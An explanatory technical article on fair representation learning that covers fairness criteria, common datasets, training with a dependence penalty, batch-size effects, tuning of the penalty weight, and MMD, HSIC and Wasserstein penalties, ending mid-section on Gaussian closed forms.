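# Fair representation learning with a penalty on dependence between encoder outputs and sensitive attributes

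## Encoders, sensitive attributes and what counts as fair

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making decisions about people without relying on sensitive characteristics such as age, gender or race. The methods apply to models in which a neural network, called the encoder, turns an input (a text, a loan application, a medical record) into a vector of numbers, and a classifier makes the decision from that vector alone. They train the encoder so that the vector still supports the decision but carries little information about the sensitive characteristic, usually by adding to the training loss a penalty on the statistical dependence between the vector and the characteristic.

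The running example is a classifier of tweets. The input X is the text of one tweet, and the encoder f maps it to a representation Z = f(X). The main task label Y is 1 if the tweet mentioned another user and 0 otherwise. The mention is removed from the text, so the classifier has to infer it from the remaining words. Its prediction is Ŷ. The sensitive attribute S is the writer's age group, either 18 to 34 or 35 and over, though gender could be used instead. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran experiments on this task with vectors of 300 numbers. They were motivated by decisions about credit, insurance and hiring, but knew of no public dataset that combined text, labels for such decisions and the writers' attributes. Suppose that a platform shows tweets with Ŷ = 1 to more readers, so that the prediction has consequences.

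### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject leaving S out of the input, which they call "fairness through unawareness", because of redundant encodings, meaning other features that predict the attribute. For example, postcodes correlate with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024, *10 Years of Fair Representations*). Redlining, in which lenders refuse financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour, works through that correlation. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list it as a form of discrimination by proxy. They also cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting the relevant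 fields from his own profile would have protected him very little.

A tweet has no age field to delete. The proxies are word choice, spelling and sentence structure, which contain thousands of weak signals, too many to list and remove. Elazar and Goldberg measured how well a network could predict sensitive attributes from these signals. On data where guessing is right half the time, a network trained directly to predict the author's age from a tweet reached 64.8% accuracy, and one trained to predict gender reached 67.7%.

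Their more telling result came from an encoder trained only to predict mentions. They froze it and trained a new classifier on its vectors, and this classifier recovered age with 59.4% accuracy and gender with 60.1%. The two age groups were equally common among tweets with and without mentions, so the encoder picked up information about age from the wording of the tweets, even though knowing the author's age would not by itself have helped it predict mentions.

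Real data are rarely this balanced. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a set of CVs with as many managers as non-managers, but few women among the managers. They imitated this imbalance by drawing 80% of the tweets in one class, and 20% in the other, from the same demographic group. A classifier could then predict the writer's race from the output of an encoder trained to predict sentiment with 73.5% accuracy, up from 64.5% on balanced data. For the encoder trained to predict mentions, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% for gender and hardly changed for age.

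The same holds for DeepMoji, a network built without demographics in mind and trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a sentence. Elazar and Goldberg recovered race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%, about as well as their own networks did when trained to predict those attributes directly.

### Base rates, demographic parity and equalised odds

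Making an encoder fair requires first defining a fair decision, and the common criteria conflict. The easiest way to tell them apart is by counting, here with an imaginary set of 200 tweets, half from each of two age groups.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, P(Y = 1 | S = s). It depends only on the data, not on any classifier.

| Author's age | Mentions a user (Y = 1) | Does not (Y = 0) | Base rate |
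|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 35 or over | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the classifier to give positive decisions to both groups at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1). The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two rates, and it is zero in the next table.

| Author's age | Shown to more readers (Ŷ = 1) | Not shown (Ŷ = 0) | Positive rate |
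|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| 35 or over | 45 | 55 | 45% |

The definition does not use Y, so parity would hold even if all 45 younger authors had written tweets that really mention someone and 15 of the 45 older authors had not. A perfect classifier would reproduce the base rates and so have a gap of 30 percentage points, which is one of the objections Hardt and colleagues raise.

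They instead proposed equalised odds, which requires Ŷ to be independent of S given Y. With yes-or-no labels, this means the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of real positives that the classifier accepts) and the same false positive rate (the share of real negatives that it accepts).

| Author's age | Accepted among Y = 1 | True positive rate | Accepted among Y = 0 | False positive rate |
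|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 48 of 60 | 80% | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| 35 or over | 24 of 30 | 80% | 7 of 70 | 10% |

This classifier meets equalised odds, but it shows 52 tweets by younger authors and 31 by older ones, a parity gap of 21 points. A group with base rate b receives positive decisions at the rate TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups share both rates but differ in b, they receive positive decisions at the same rate only when TPR equals FPR, meaning the decision is independent of the true label. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only one of the two rates to be equal across groups.

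All of these are statements about group averages. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, stress that such definitions are easy to check and need no assumptions about the data, but give no guarantee to any particular person. Penalties on dependence belong with these group criteria. Dwork and colleagues proposed the rival approach, which requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. People must first agree on how to measure similarity for the task, which is itself a hard problem in fairness.

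### Independence of the representation

The encoder should make Z independent of S, which is stricter than either criterion in one respect. Independence means that for every region A of the vector space, P(Z in A | S = 0) = P(Z in A | S = 1). Equivalently, seeing the vector should not change the odds on the author's age. *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) calls such a representation disentangled. The word has wider meanings elsewhere, but here it means only "independent of S".

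If the encoder output Z is independent of the sensitive attribute, any classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity, whatever the task. Such a classifier accepts the vectors in some region A and rejects the rest, and the two groups' vectors fall in A at the same rate.

A classifier can satisfy parity even when the representation it uses depends on the sensitive attribute S. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, one measuring how conversational a tweet is and the other giving its author's age. If the first number has the same distribution in both age groups, a classifier that uses only that number satisfies parity, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors could still recover the author's age. Making only the final prediction independent of S therefore doesn't remove information about S from the representation.

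Researchers have built methods of both kinds. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) train a second network to predict S from Z. They contrast this with a concurrent approach in which that network receives only the classifier's output. A network given Z can do anything that one given the output can do, and more, so preventing it from predicting S is the stronger result.

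Independence of Z and S does not guarantee equalised odds, even when Y and S are both evenly split. Elazar and Goldberg offer a proof that it does in that case, but they show only that the true and false positive rates have the same *sum* in each group, and then treat the rates themselves as equal. For example, suppose each age group has 50 tweets with mentions and 50 without, and Z is a single digit that the classifier copies as its answer. Among younger authors, Z is 1 for 40 of the tweets with mentions and 10 of those without, and among older authors it is 1 for 25 of each. Z is 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of S, but the true positive rates are 80% for younger authors and 50% for older ones. A method that aims at equalised odds has to seek independence of Z and S within each value of Y, which Madras and colleagues do by also giving the guessing network the label.

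### One known task, or vectors for other people to use

Whether it matters that Z still contains the sensitive attribute depends on who will use Z. Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two purposes, which they call fair allocation and invariant representations.

In fair allocation, one organisation trains the encoder and classifier together for a single task known in advance, and fairness is judged by the final decisions. The platform in the running example is in this position if it only wants to rank tweets. Cerrato and colleagues think that better-understood alternatives to fair representation learning may currently be preferable here, partly because the vectors are hard to interpret. They also note that if S may be used at decision time, adjusting a finished classifier's outputs is provably optimal.

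Invariant representations are meant for cases where the later tasks are unknown. Dwork and colleagues took their example from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report that a tracking company sorted a website's visitors into 66 market segments, and that the bank Capital One used only the segment to choose which credit card to show each visitor. Here the tracking company is the data owner and the bank is the vendor. If the owner releases only invariant representations, perhaps under a regulator's supervision, it doesn't need to trust the vendor or inspect its classifier. Madras and colleagues describe two kinds of vendor to guard against, an indifferent one that cares only about accuracy and an adversarial one that tries to discriminate.

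Cerrato and colleagues regard this division of labour as the one advantage unique to fair representation learning. It also makes the encoder's task much harder, since no classifier later trained on the vectors should be able to recover the sensitive attribute. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a vendor with a more powerful model than the one used to clean the data may recover it.

Even exact independence applies only to the attribute as someone defined it. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses data cleaned of HIV status but may still be able to single out people with AIDS, who are a subset of those who are HIV-positive. Similarly, vectors independent of an age split at 35 could still distinguish 18-year-old authors from 34-year-old ones.

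### Origins

Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea of a fair intermediate representation, but they assumed that the measure of similarity between people was given and had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, learned the representation from data. It consisted of prototypes, points in the input space to which each person belongs with a probability that falls with distance, and training pushed the average probability of each prototype to be the same in both groups. According to Pitassi and Zemel's lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), an initial formulation trained the encoder against a network predicting S, but training was unstable and the prototypes were a tractable substitute. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, replaced the prototypes with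 continuous vectors from a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each input as a probability distribution from which it can be reconstructed. They added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two groups' vectors computed from pairwise similarities. In the same year, Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey returned to training the encoder against a network predicting S. In 2018, Madras and colleagues tied that network's objective to particular fairness criteria and tested whether the resulting vectors stayed fair on new tasks.

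### The recurring datasets

Six datasets come up again and again in the experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Main task | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users | Sentiment, or whether the tweet mentions a user | Race, inferred from place and wording |
| PAN16 | Tweets by 436 Twitter users, up to 1,000 each | Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age or gender, two categories each |
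| UCI Adult | 45,222 US census records with 14 attributes | Income above $50,000 a year | Usually gender |
| Bias in Bios | About 400,000 online biographies | Which of 28 occupations the person has | Gender |
| Moji | Tweets from DIAL, encoded with DeepMoji | Sentiment, taken from emojis | Race, as in DIAL |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces | One of 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling | Usually gender |

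The labels for S are not equally reliable. In PAN16, annotators took ages from birth dates or the starting dates of degrees on LinkedIn, and gender from names and photographs, leaving out unclear cases. In DIAL, a statistical model inferred race partly from the words of the tweets themselves. Elazar and Goldberg kept only labels with a confidence above 80% and describe the result as an extreme case in which language is very predictive of the attribute. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9% accuracy. An encoder that passes a test on DIAL has therefore removed a writing style used as a proxy for race, which is not quite the same as removing information about race itself.

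Elazar and Goldberg also balance their tweets, as do Colombo and colleagues, so that Y and S are each split evenly and a blind guess is right half the time. Adult is not balanced this way. Roughly 31% of the men and 11% of the women in it earn more than $50,000, so the choice between demographic parity and equalised odds changes which classifier counts as fair.

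## The training loss and the single training loop

To push an encoder towards independence, Colombo and colleagues train it together with its classifier on a loss with two terms:

L(θ, φ) = CE(C(Z), Y) + λ · R(Z, S), where Z = f(X)

θ and φ are the weights of the encoder f and the classifier C. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training tweets, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. With natural logarithms, a tweet's loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. R is the disentanglement penalty, which grows with the dependence between Z and S, and λ sets how much R counts relative to the classification loss. Cerrato and colleagues write the same trade-off as (1 − γ) times the classification loss plus γ times the fairness loss. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the form above with λ = γ/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 to λ =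 9.

The classifier's weights φ appear only in the cross-entropy, so the penalty directly changes only the encoder's weights θ. Gradient descent moves φ against ∂CE/∂φ and θ against ∂CE/∂θ + λ · ∂R/∂θ. The penalty still affects the classifier indirectly, because it changes the vectors the classifier receives. Suppose that a slang word makes a mention more likely and also indicates that its writer is young. Keeping a trace of the word in Z lowers the classification loss but raises the penalty, and λ determines which effect is larger.

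With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and Z keeps the information about age and gender that Elazar and Goldberg recovered. An encoder can bring R to zero by giving every tweet the same vector. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Fair Learning* that such a constant map removes the dependence on S but is useless for prediction. If half the tweets mention someone, the best a classifier can do with a constant vector is predict 50% every time, which gives a loss of 0.69 for any λ. The encoder that minimises the loss therefore never has R above 0.69/λ, since its loss would then be higher than that of a constant output. This limit is 0.07 at λ = 10. At λ = 0.1 it is 6.9, a value some penalties can never reach.

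A large λ doesn't have to make the encoder output a constant vector. If the wording of tweets holds age-independent clues to mentions, an encoder can keep those clues and still have R = 0. Training may not find such an encoder, though, and in some of Colombo and colleagues' runs main-task accuracy fell close to chance. Shi and colleagues add a third term to their loss that rewards dependence between Z and Y, to further encourage informative vectors.

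### One pass through the loop

Algorithm 1 of Colombo and colleagues lists four steps for each pass: sample a batch, compute the classification loss, compute the disentanglement loss, update the weights. With the encoding and the split by S written out, it looks like this:

```
initialise encoder weights θ and classifier weights φ
repeat until θ and φ converge:
    sample a batch of examples (x, s, y)
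    z      = f(x)                      # encode the batch
    L_task = cross_entropy(C(z), y)    # classification loss
    Z0, Z1 = z where s = 0, z where s = 1
    L_dis  = R(Z0, Z1)                 # disentanglement loss
    update θ and φ with AdamW on L_task + λ * L_dis
return θ, φ
```

The encoder processes each batch once, and both losses use the resulting vectors. R compares Z0 and Z1, here the vectors of younger and older writers, and returns one number. A single backward pass through the network then computes the gradient of the whole sum. AdamW uses this gradient to update the weights. It is a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

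Training uses only one loop because the penalty R is a fixed formula with no weights of its own. An adversary is a network that needs retraining whenever the encoder changes, which requires an inner loop of extra updates.

The training loop uses the sensitive attribute s only to split each batch in two. The platform makes predictions by computing C(f(x)), which does not take s as an input. It therefore needs the ages of the writers in its training data, and of some held-out writers to check the result, but not the age of anyone who tweets afterwards. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, contrast their batch penalty with Fair Normalizing Flows, which trains a separate encoder for each group and so requires a person's group before it can encode their data. They see this as a conflict with privacy, because the organisation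 would have to keep collecting the attribute it is trying to ignore.

Training also requires choosing a learning rate, how long to train, which version of the model to keep, and when to apply the penalty. Colombo and colleagues trained a recurrent encoder, which reads text in sequence, from random weights for 30,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001. They also fine-tuned BERT, a much larger network already trained on general text, for 10,000 updates at a tenth of that rate. For both, they kept the version with the best disentanglement on validation data. In *fairret*, a library of fairness penalties on a classifier's predictions, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) kept λ at 0 for the first 20 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to avoid constraining the model before it had learned anything.

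### Time saved

Colombo and colleagues timed the single loop on DIAL, using batches of 64 tweets and one NVIDIA V100 GPU. They compared five penalties that have no trainable weights against an adversary and against a network that estimates the mutual information between Z and S.

| Penalty | Time per epoch, recurrent encoder | Time per epoch, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Five penalties without weights | 507–544 | 2,290–2,347 |
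| Adversary | 551 | 2,424 |
| Mutual information estimator | 663 | 2,689 |

They give no unit for the time, but it is presumably in seconds. If it were in minutes, their 10,000 updates of BERT would have taken more than three days, and they report about three hours.

The single loop took 18 to 24% less training time than the mutual information estimator with the recurrent encoder, and 13 to 15% less with BERT. It took 1 to 8% less time than the adversary with the recurrent encoder, and 3 to 6% less with BERT. That is not much, probably because the encoder takes up most of the time whatever the penalty. The saving in size is even smaller. The recurrent model had 2.206 million weights without an adversary and 2.220 million with one, a difference that Colombo and colleagues call marginal.

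The better argument for the single loop is that it leaves fewer things to tune. An adversary or an estimator needs an architecture, a learning rate and a number of inner updates for each encoder update, and a bad choice can spoil the result. Colombo and colleagues say that their penalties involve no additional tuning, which is a slight overstatement. The MMD they use has a kernel width, and their Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far one group's vectors must move to match the other's, has a smoothing constant. λ also has to be set, which takes a lot of computation.

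### Small groups in small batches

The loop computes R from one batch at a time, because comparing every pair of vectors in a dataset of N examples takes on the order of N² operations. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) trained a classifier with a batch penalty on 1,413 examples in 6.7 seconds. Another method, which used all the data at each step, took 416 seconds to reach about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and it ran out of memory on the Adult dataset.

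The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If 5% of the writers are 35 or over, a batch of 64 tweets has about three from that group on average. Roughly one batch in 27 has none, so there is nothing to compare, and one in six has fewer than two. This problem doesn't appear in Colombo and colleagues' experiments because they balanced S, so each batch had about 32 tweets from each group.

The estimate is also too high on average. Rychener and colleagues prove that a distance computed directly between two samples overstates, in expectation, the distance between the distributions they come from. In the simplest case, the distance is the squared difference between the two groups' means. If one coordinate of Z has variance σ² and the same distribution in both groups, the true distance is zero, but the expected value from samples of n₀ and n₁ is σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). That is 0.06σ² with 32 tweets from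 each group, and 0.35σ² with 61 from one and 3 from the other. If Z has 300 coordinates, their errors add up. The encoder can reduce this spurious penalty by shrinking σ², which discards information without making the representation fairer.

Leaving out each vector's similarity to itself and dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² corrects the bias in the squared MMD estimate. Colombo and colleagues' MMD already has this form, while their other penalties are computed by putting the batch's statistics directly into a formula. The corrected estimate is right on average but no less noisy for small groups, and it is undefined when a group has fewer than two members in the batch.

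Rychener and colleagues tested how much the bias matters, using penalties on a classifier's predictions rather than on an encoder's vectors. Batch size strongly affected accuracy and fairness with the uncorrected penalty, but had little effect with the corrected penalty or with no penalty. In a regression task with batches of four, training with the uncorrected penalty stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high loss. With batches of 50, it was still improving after 4,000 examples.

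Other studies also find that the penalty is sensitive to batch size. Buyl and colleagues took a trained, unfair classifier and computed their penalty on its predictions for 39,133 people in US census data, using batches of different sizes. Small batches gave too high a value, and the average came close to the value for the full set only once batches reached about 1,024 people. They used 4,096 in their experiments. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) compares its penalty with three others on the Adult dataset at batch sizes from 1 to 64. At the smallest sizes, the other three could not beat a naive baseline, but the new penalty did almost as well with batches of four as with the whole dataset. The smallest workable batch therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

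One remedy is to use larger batches, though memory for pairwise penalties grows with the square of the batch size. Another is to control each batch's composition. When Rychener and colleagues have a fixed dataset, they draw each batch from two separate streams, one per group, in fixed proportions. This removes random variation in the group counts, but a 5% group still gets only three places in a batch of 64. Giving it more places would improve the estimate of R, but the classification loss would then count the minority's tweets too heavily unless the programmer reweights them.

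Combining sensitive attributes divides the data into smaller groups. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) penalise the mutual information between predictions and several attributes at once. They estimate it by counting within each batch, and warn that batches must be large and include members of every subgroup. In CelebA, one of their subgroups is hundreds of times larger than another, so a batch of 64 would usually contain nobody from the smaller one.

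### Choosing the penalty weight

Penalties have different scales, so a value of λ that works for one is a poor guide to the right value for another. The squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most 2, so at λ = 0.1 it adds at most 0.2 to the loss. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's vectors have to move to match the other's, has no upper limit and grows when the encoder's outputs get larger.

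The choice of penalty weight λ also depends on the encoder. Colombo and colleagues tried λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In their results on DIAL, the listed Wasserstein weight is 10 with the recurrent encoder and 0.01 with BERT. For MMD, the weights are 10 and 0.1. These values are rough, since their discussion gives 1 as the best Wasserstein weight for the recurrent encoder.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalty weights in *Position*, writing that such a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". Its effect is hard to predict, rarely carries over to another task, and shows only after a full training run. Colombo and colleagues tested five values of λ across all their methods, tasks and encoders, which meant training 280 networks for three to five hours each. Trying five weights instead of one multiplies training time by five, an increase far larger than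 the few per cent that the single loop saves over an adversary.

There is often no objectively best λ. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) gives this as its reason for training models at 20 weights from 0 to 0.95 and comparing them by Pareto-optimality, which means discarding any model that another beats on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other.

Some trade-offs may be out of reach for every λ. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a task loss of cos x and a penalty of sin x, where x lies between 0 and π/2. If the penalty must not exceed 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, with a task loss of 0.87. But minimising cos x + λ sin x gives x = π/2 for every λ below 1, which exceeds the limit, and x = 0 for every λ above 1, which brings the penalty to zero but gives the highest possible task loss. No λ gives a value of x in between. With BERT, Colombo and colleagues saw a similarly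 steep transition between light protection that did not hurt the main task and strong protection that destroyed the features the task needed. A trade-off curve of this shape could explain the transition, although their five widely spaced values of λ could also have missed usable settings in between.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer to fix the permitted level ε of the penalty R and let its weight λ adjust during training. After each step, λ becomes λ + η(R − ε), or zero if that is negative, where η is a step size. The weight therefore rises when the penalty is above ε and falls when it is below. In a test where a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, this method met the target across a wide range of step sizes, while none of the fixed weights they tried met it. The method also worked on the cosine example, but only with extra damping.

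*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses a related rule with an adversary. The rule changes λ after every epoch in proportion to the measured fairness gap and keeps it between 0.1 and 1.

These rules suit a limit that people can interpret, such as a parity gap of at most two percentage points. It is harder to say what an attacker could learn from a representation with an MMD of 0.02, so when the penalty is on the representation, choosing ε may take as much trial and error as choosing λ. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that meets the limit on the training data may not meet it on new data.

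### Only one layer is covered

A neural network computes many intermediate vectors, but R measures dependence in only one of them. The protection extends to later layers and to any classifier that uses only Z, but not to earlier layers. Shi and colleagues, for instance, train a compact encoder on top of a large frozen network. Their penalty applies to the compact encoder's output and leaves the frozen network's vectors unchanged. To keep the protection, an organisation that shares vectors has to take them from the penalised layer or a later one.

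The choice of layer also affects fairness. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) compares a Wasserstein penalty at different layers of a small classifier. Accuracy hardly changed, but the last hidden layer gave the fairest results. Other layers were slightly less fair on Bias in Bios and much less fair on Moji.

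## Penalties computed directly from a batch

Every fixed formula for comparing the two groups' vectors, Z0 and Z1, misses some differences between them, and an encoder that gains from keeping age in Z may store it in the differences the formula misses. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) are still common choices, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes both among its four widely used baselines.

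### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(z, z′) is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Colombo and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ sets how quickly: vectors at distance σ have a similarity of 0.61, and vectors at distance 3σ have a similarity of 0.01. The squared MMD adds up the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups:

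MMD² = E k(Z0, Z0′) + E k(Z1, Z1′) − 2 · E k(Z0, Z1)

Z0′ and Z1′ are second, independent draws from the same groups as Z0 and Z1. (This expression is the square of the MMD, though Colombo and colleagues print it as the MMD.) If both age groups have the same distribution of vectors, all three averages are equal and the terms cancel.

For example, suppose Z is a single number, σ is 1, two younger writers have the values 0 and 1, and two older writers have 2 and 3. The average similarity within each group, including each vector's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.61 + 0.61)/4 = 0.80. The four similarities between groups are 0.14, 0.01, 0.61 and 0.14, and their average is 0.22. The squared MMD is therefore 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the upward bias and gives 0.77. An estimate without self-pairs can be negative when the groups are alike, as Gretton, Borgwardt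 and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of f(Z) over smooth functions f. With a kernel, the value at a point t of the f that maximizes this difference is proportional to the average similarity of t to one group minus its average similarity to the other. Gretton and colleagues plot this function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between. The MMD can therefore detect a difference in shape even when the means and variances are equal.

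With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which Louizos and colleagues describe as matching all of their moments (mean, variance, skew and so on). Some other kernels lack this property. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

In practice, σ limits what a Gaussian kernel can detect. If the two groups in the example were at {0, 1} and {100, 101}, every similarity between them would be practically zero. Moving one group slightly closer would barely change the penalty, so its gradient would be close to zero. When σ is much larger than all the distances, the squared MMD is close to ‖μ0 − μ1‖²/σ², where μ0 and μ1 are the groups' mean vectors, so differences in the shape of the distributions hardly affect the penalty.

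The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the batch size, but a batch of 64 tweets has only 2,016. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), a study of image generators, avoids the memory limit on large batches by processing them in chunks and accumulating the exact gradient. In its tests, comparing each batch with a fixed, stored summary of the target data also kept the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) accurate in small batches. A fairness penalty can't use a fixed summary in the same way, because both groups' vectors change whenever the encoder does.

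Another way to reduce computation is to replace each vector with D random Fourier features. Their inner products approximate the kernel, so the program never builds the n × n table of similarities. *Bipartite Graph Variational Auto-Encoder with Fair Latent Representation* (2024) uses these features for HSIC.

### HSIC and its link to MMD

HSIC measures the dependence between Z and S without first splitting the batch by group. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, write it as a sum of squared covariances between functions of Z and functions of S, where the two kernels determine which functions enter the sum. If both kernels are rich enough, the sum is zero only when Z and S are independent. The usual batch estimate is:

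HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K is the n × n table of similarities between vectors, L is the same table for the attribute values, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages from rows and columns. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) was an early paper to use this estimate for fairness, with Gaussian kernels for both K and L. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) reports that a closely related estimate takes on the order of n² operations and has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

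With two groups, HSIC is the squared MMD multiplied by a constant. To derive this, code S as 0 or 1, let p be the share of people with S = 1, and use a linear kernel on S, which is just the product s · s′. Each kernel on Z corresponds to a list of features φ(z), infinitely long for the Gaussian kernel, such that k(z, z′) is the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′). Let m0 and m1 be the average of φ(Z) in each group. The MMD is then the length of m1 − m0, and HSIC is the squared length of the covariance between φ(Z) and S:

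Cov(φ(Z), S) = E[φ(Z) · S] − E[φ(Z)] · E[S]

= p · m1 − p · (p · m1 + (1 − p) · m0)

= p(1 − p) · (m1 − m0)

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

The identity also holds exactly within a batch if p is the share in that batch, the MMD includes self-pairs, and the divisor in HSIC is n² instead of (n − 1)². In the example, p is one half and HSIC is 1.16/16 = 0.073.

So with two groups, HSIC has the same strengths and weaknesses as MMD but a different scale. Matching a given MMD penalty needs a weight λ 16 times as large when the groups are equal in size, and 443 times as large when one group makes up 5% of the data. If λ is tuned for HSIC on the balanced data and reused on the unbalanced data, the penalty is about 28 times weaker for the same difference between groups. HSIC can still be computed on a batch that contains nobody from the smaller group, where it is zero and the MMD is undefined.

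*Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007) gives a version of this link between HSIC and MMD for a particular numerical coding of two labels. Lopez and colleagues extend it to any discrete attribute, using a kernel on S that is 1 when two people share a group and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then a weighted sum of the squared MMDs between pairs of groups, so the penalty of Louizos and colleagues is a special case. (For two groups, this kernel doubles the constant to 2p²(1 − p)².) *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) shows that the weights are equal if all groups are equally common. The main reason to prefer HSIC is that the same formula also works for a continuous attribute, such as age in years.

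Simplifying the kernel on Z weakens the guarantee. With a linear kernel on Z, HSIC compares only the groups' means. Sadeghi and colleagues use a version that applies functions to S but uses the coordinates of Z unchanged, which lets them solve for the best encoder in closed form. They argue that this version captures every kind of dependence when Z is approximately Gaussian. They acknowledge that otherwise it measures only whether the mean of Z varies with S.

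### The Wasserstein distance and Sinkhorn's approximation

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one group's vectors have to travel to end up distributed like the other's. A transport plan Π records how much weight goes from each vector i in Z0 to each vector j in Z1, with equal weight on every vector within a group:

W = min over Π of Σ Π_ij · ‖z_i − z_j‖

In the example, turning {0, 1} into {2, 3} requires moving the points by an average of 2, so W = 2. If the second group were at {100, 101}, W would be 100, and its gradient would still pull the groups together, while the gradient of the MMD would have vanished. W is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it doesn't require choosing a kernel width.

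It is slower to compute, however, because finding the best plan is a linear programme that takes on the order of n³ log n operations. Sinkhorn's approximation adds ε · Σ Π_ij log Π_ij to the cost, which favours plans that spread the weight out. The algorithm computes exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖/ε) for every pair of vectors, then rescales the rows and columns of this table in turn until each sums to the weight of its vector. Each round takes on the order of n² operations.

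*ReBaPL* (2025), a paper on adapting vision-language models, reports that on small batches Sinkhorn's method usually needs so many rounds that it takes at least as long as the exact solution. The paper therefore uses the exact distance. This suggests that speed is not the main reason to use Sinkhorn's method on a batch of 64.

The added term also makes the cost of comparing a group with itself differ from zero. With ε = 1, the best plan for turning {0, 1} into {0, 1} needlessly swaps 27% of the weight. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each group's cost against itself:

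SD = W_ε(Z0, Z1) − ½ · W_ε(Z0, Z0) − ½ · W_ε(Z1, Z1)

The smoothing constant ε moves the penalty SD between the Wasserstein and MMD families. As ε approaches zero, SD approaches the Wasserstein distance, which is 2 in the example. As ε grows, each vector spreads its weight evenly, and SD approaches the average distance between groups minus half the average distance within each group, which is 2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5. This limit is, up to a constant factor, a squared MMD with negative distance as the kernel.

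Smoothing helps because the exact distance is very noisy in high dimensions. Suppose both groups have the same distribution, with 300 independent standard normal coordinates. Any two vectors are about √600 = 24.5 apart. With 32 vectors per group, partners are more than 20 apart even in the best matching, although the true distance is zero. With a very large ε, the smoothed value for the same batch is about 24.5/32 = 0.8, because the self-comparisons cancel most of the error.

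### Closed forms for Gaussian groups

Colombo and colleagues also try three penalties that avoid comparing pairs. They treat each group's vectors as a Gaussian distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix, meaning that the coordinates are uncorrelated within a group. Each group then reduces to a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for every coordinate. Write δ for the difference μ0 − μ1 in one coordinate. The squared Wasserstein distance, in the version that squares the distances travelled, becomes a sum over coordinates:

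W₂² = Σ [δ² + (τ0 − τ1)²]

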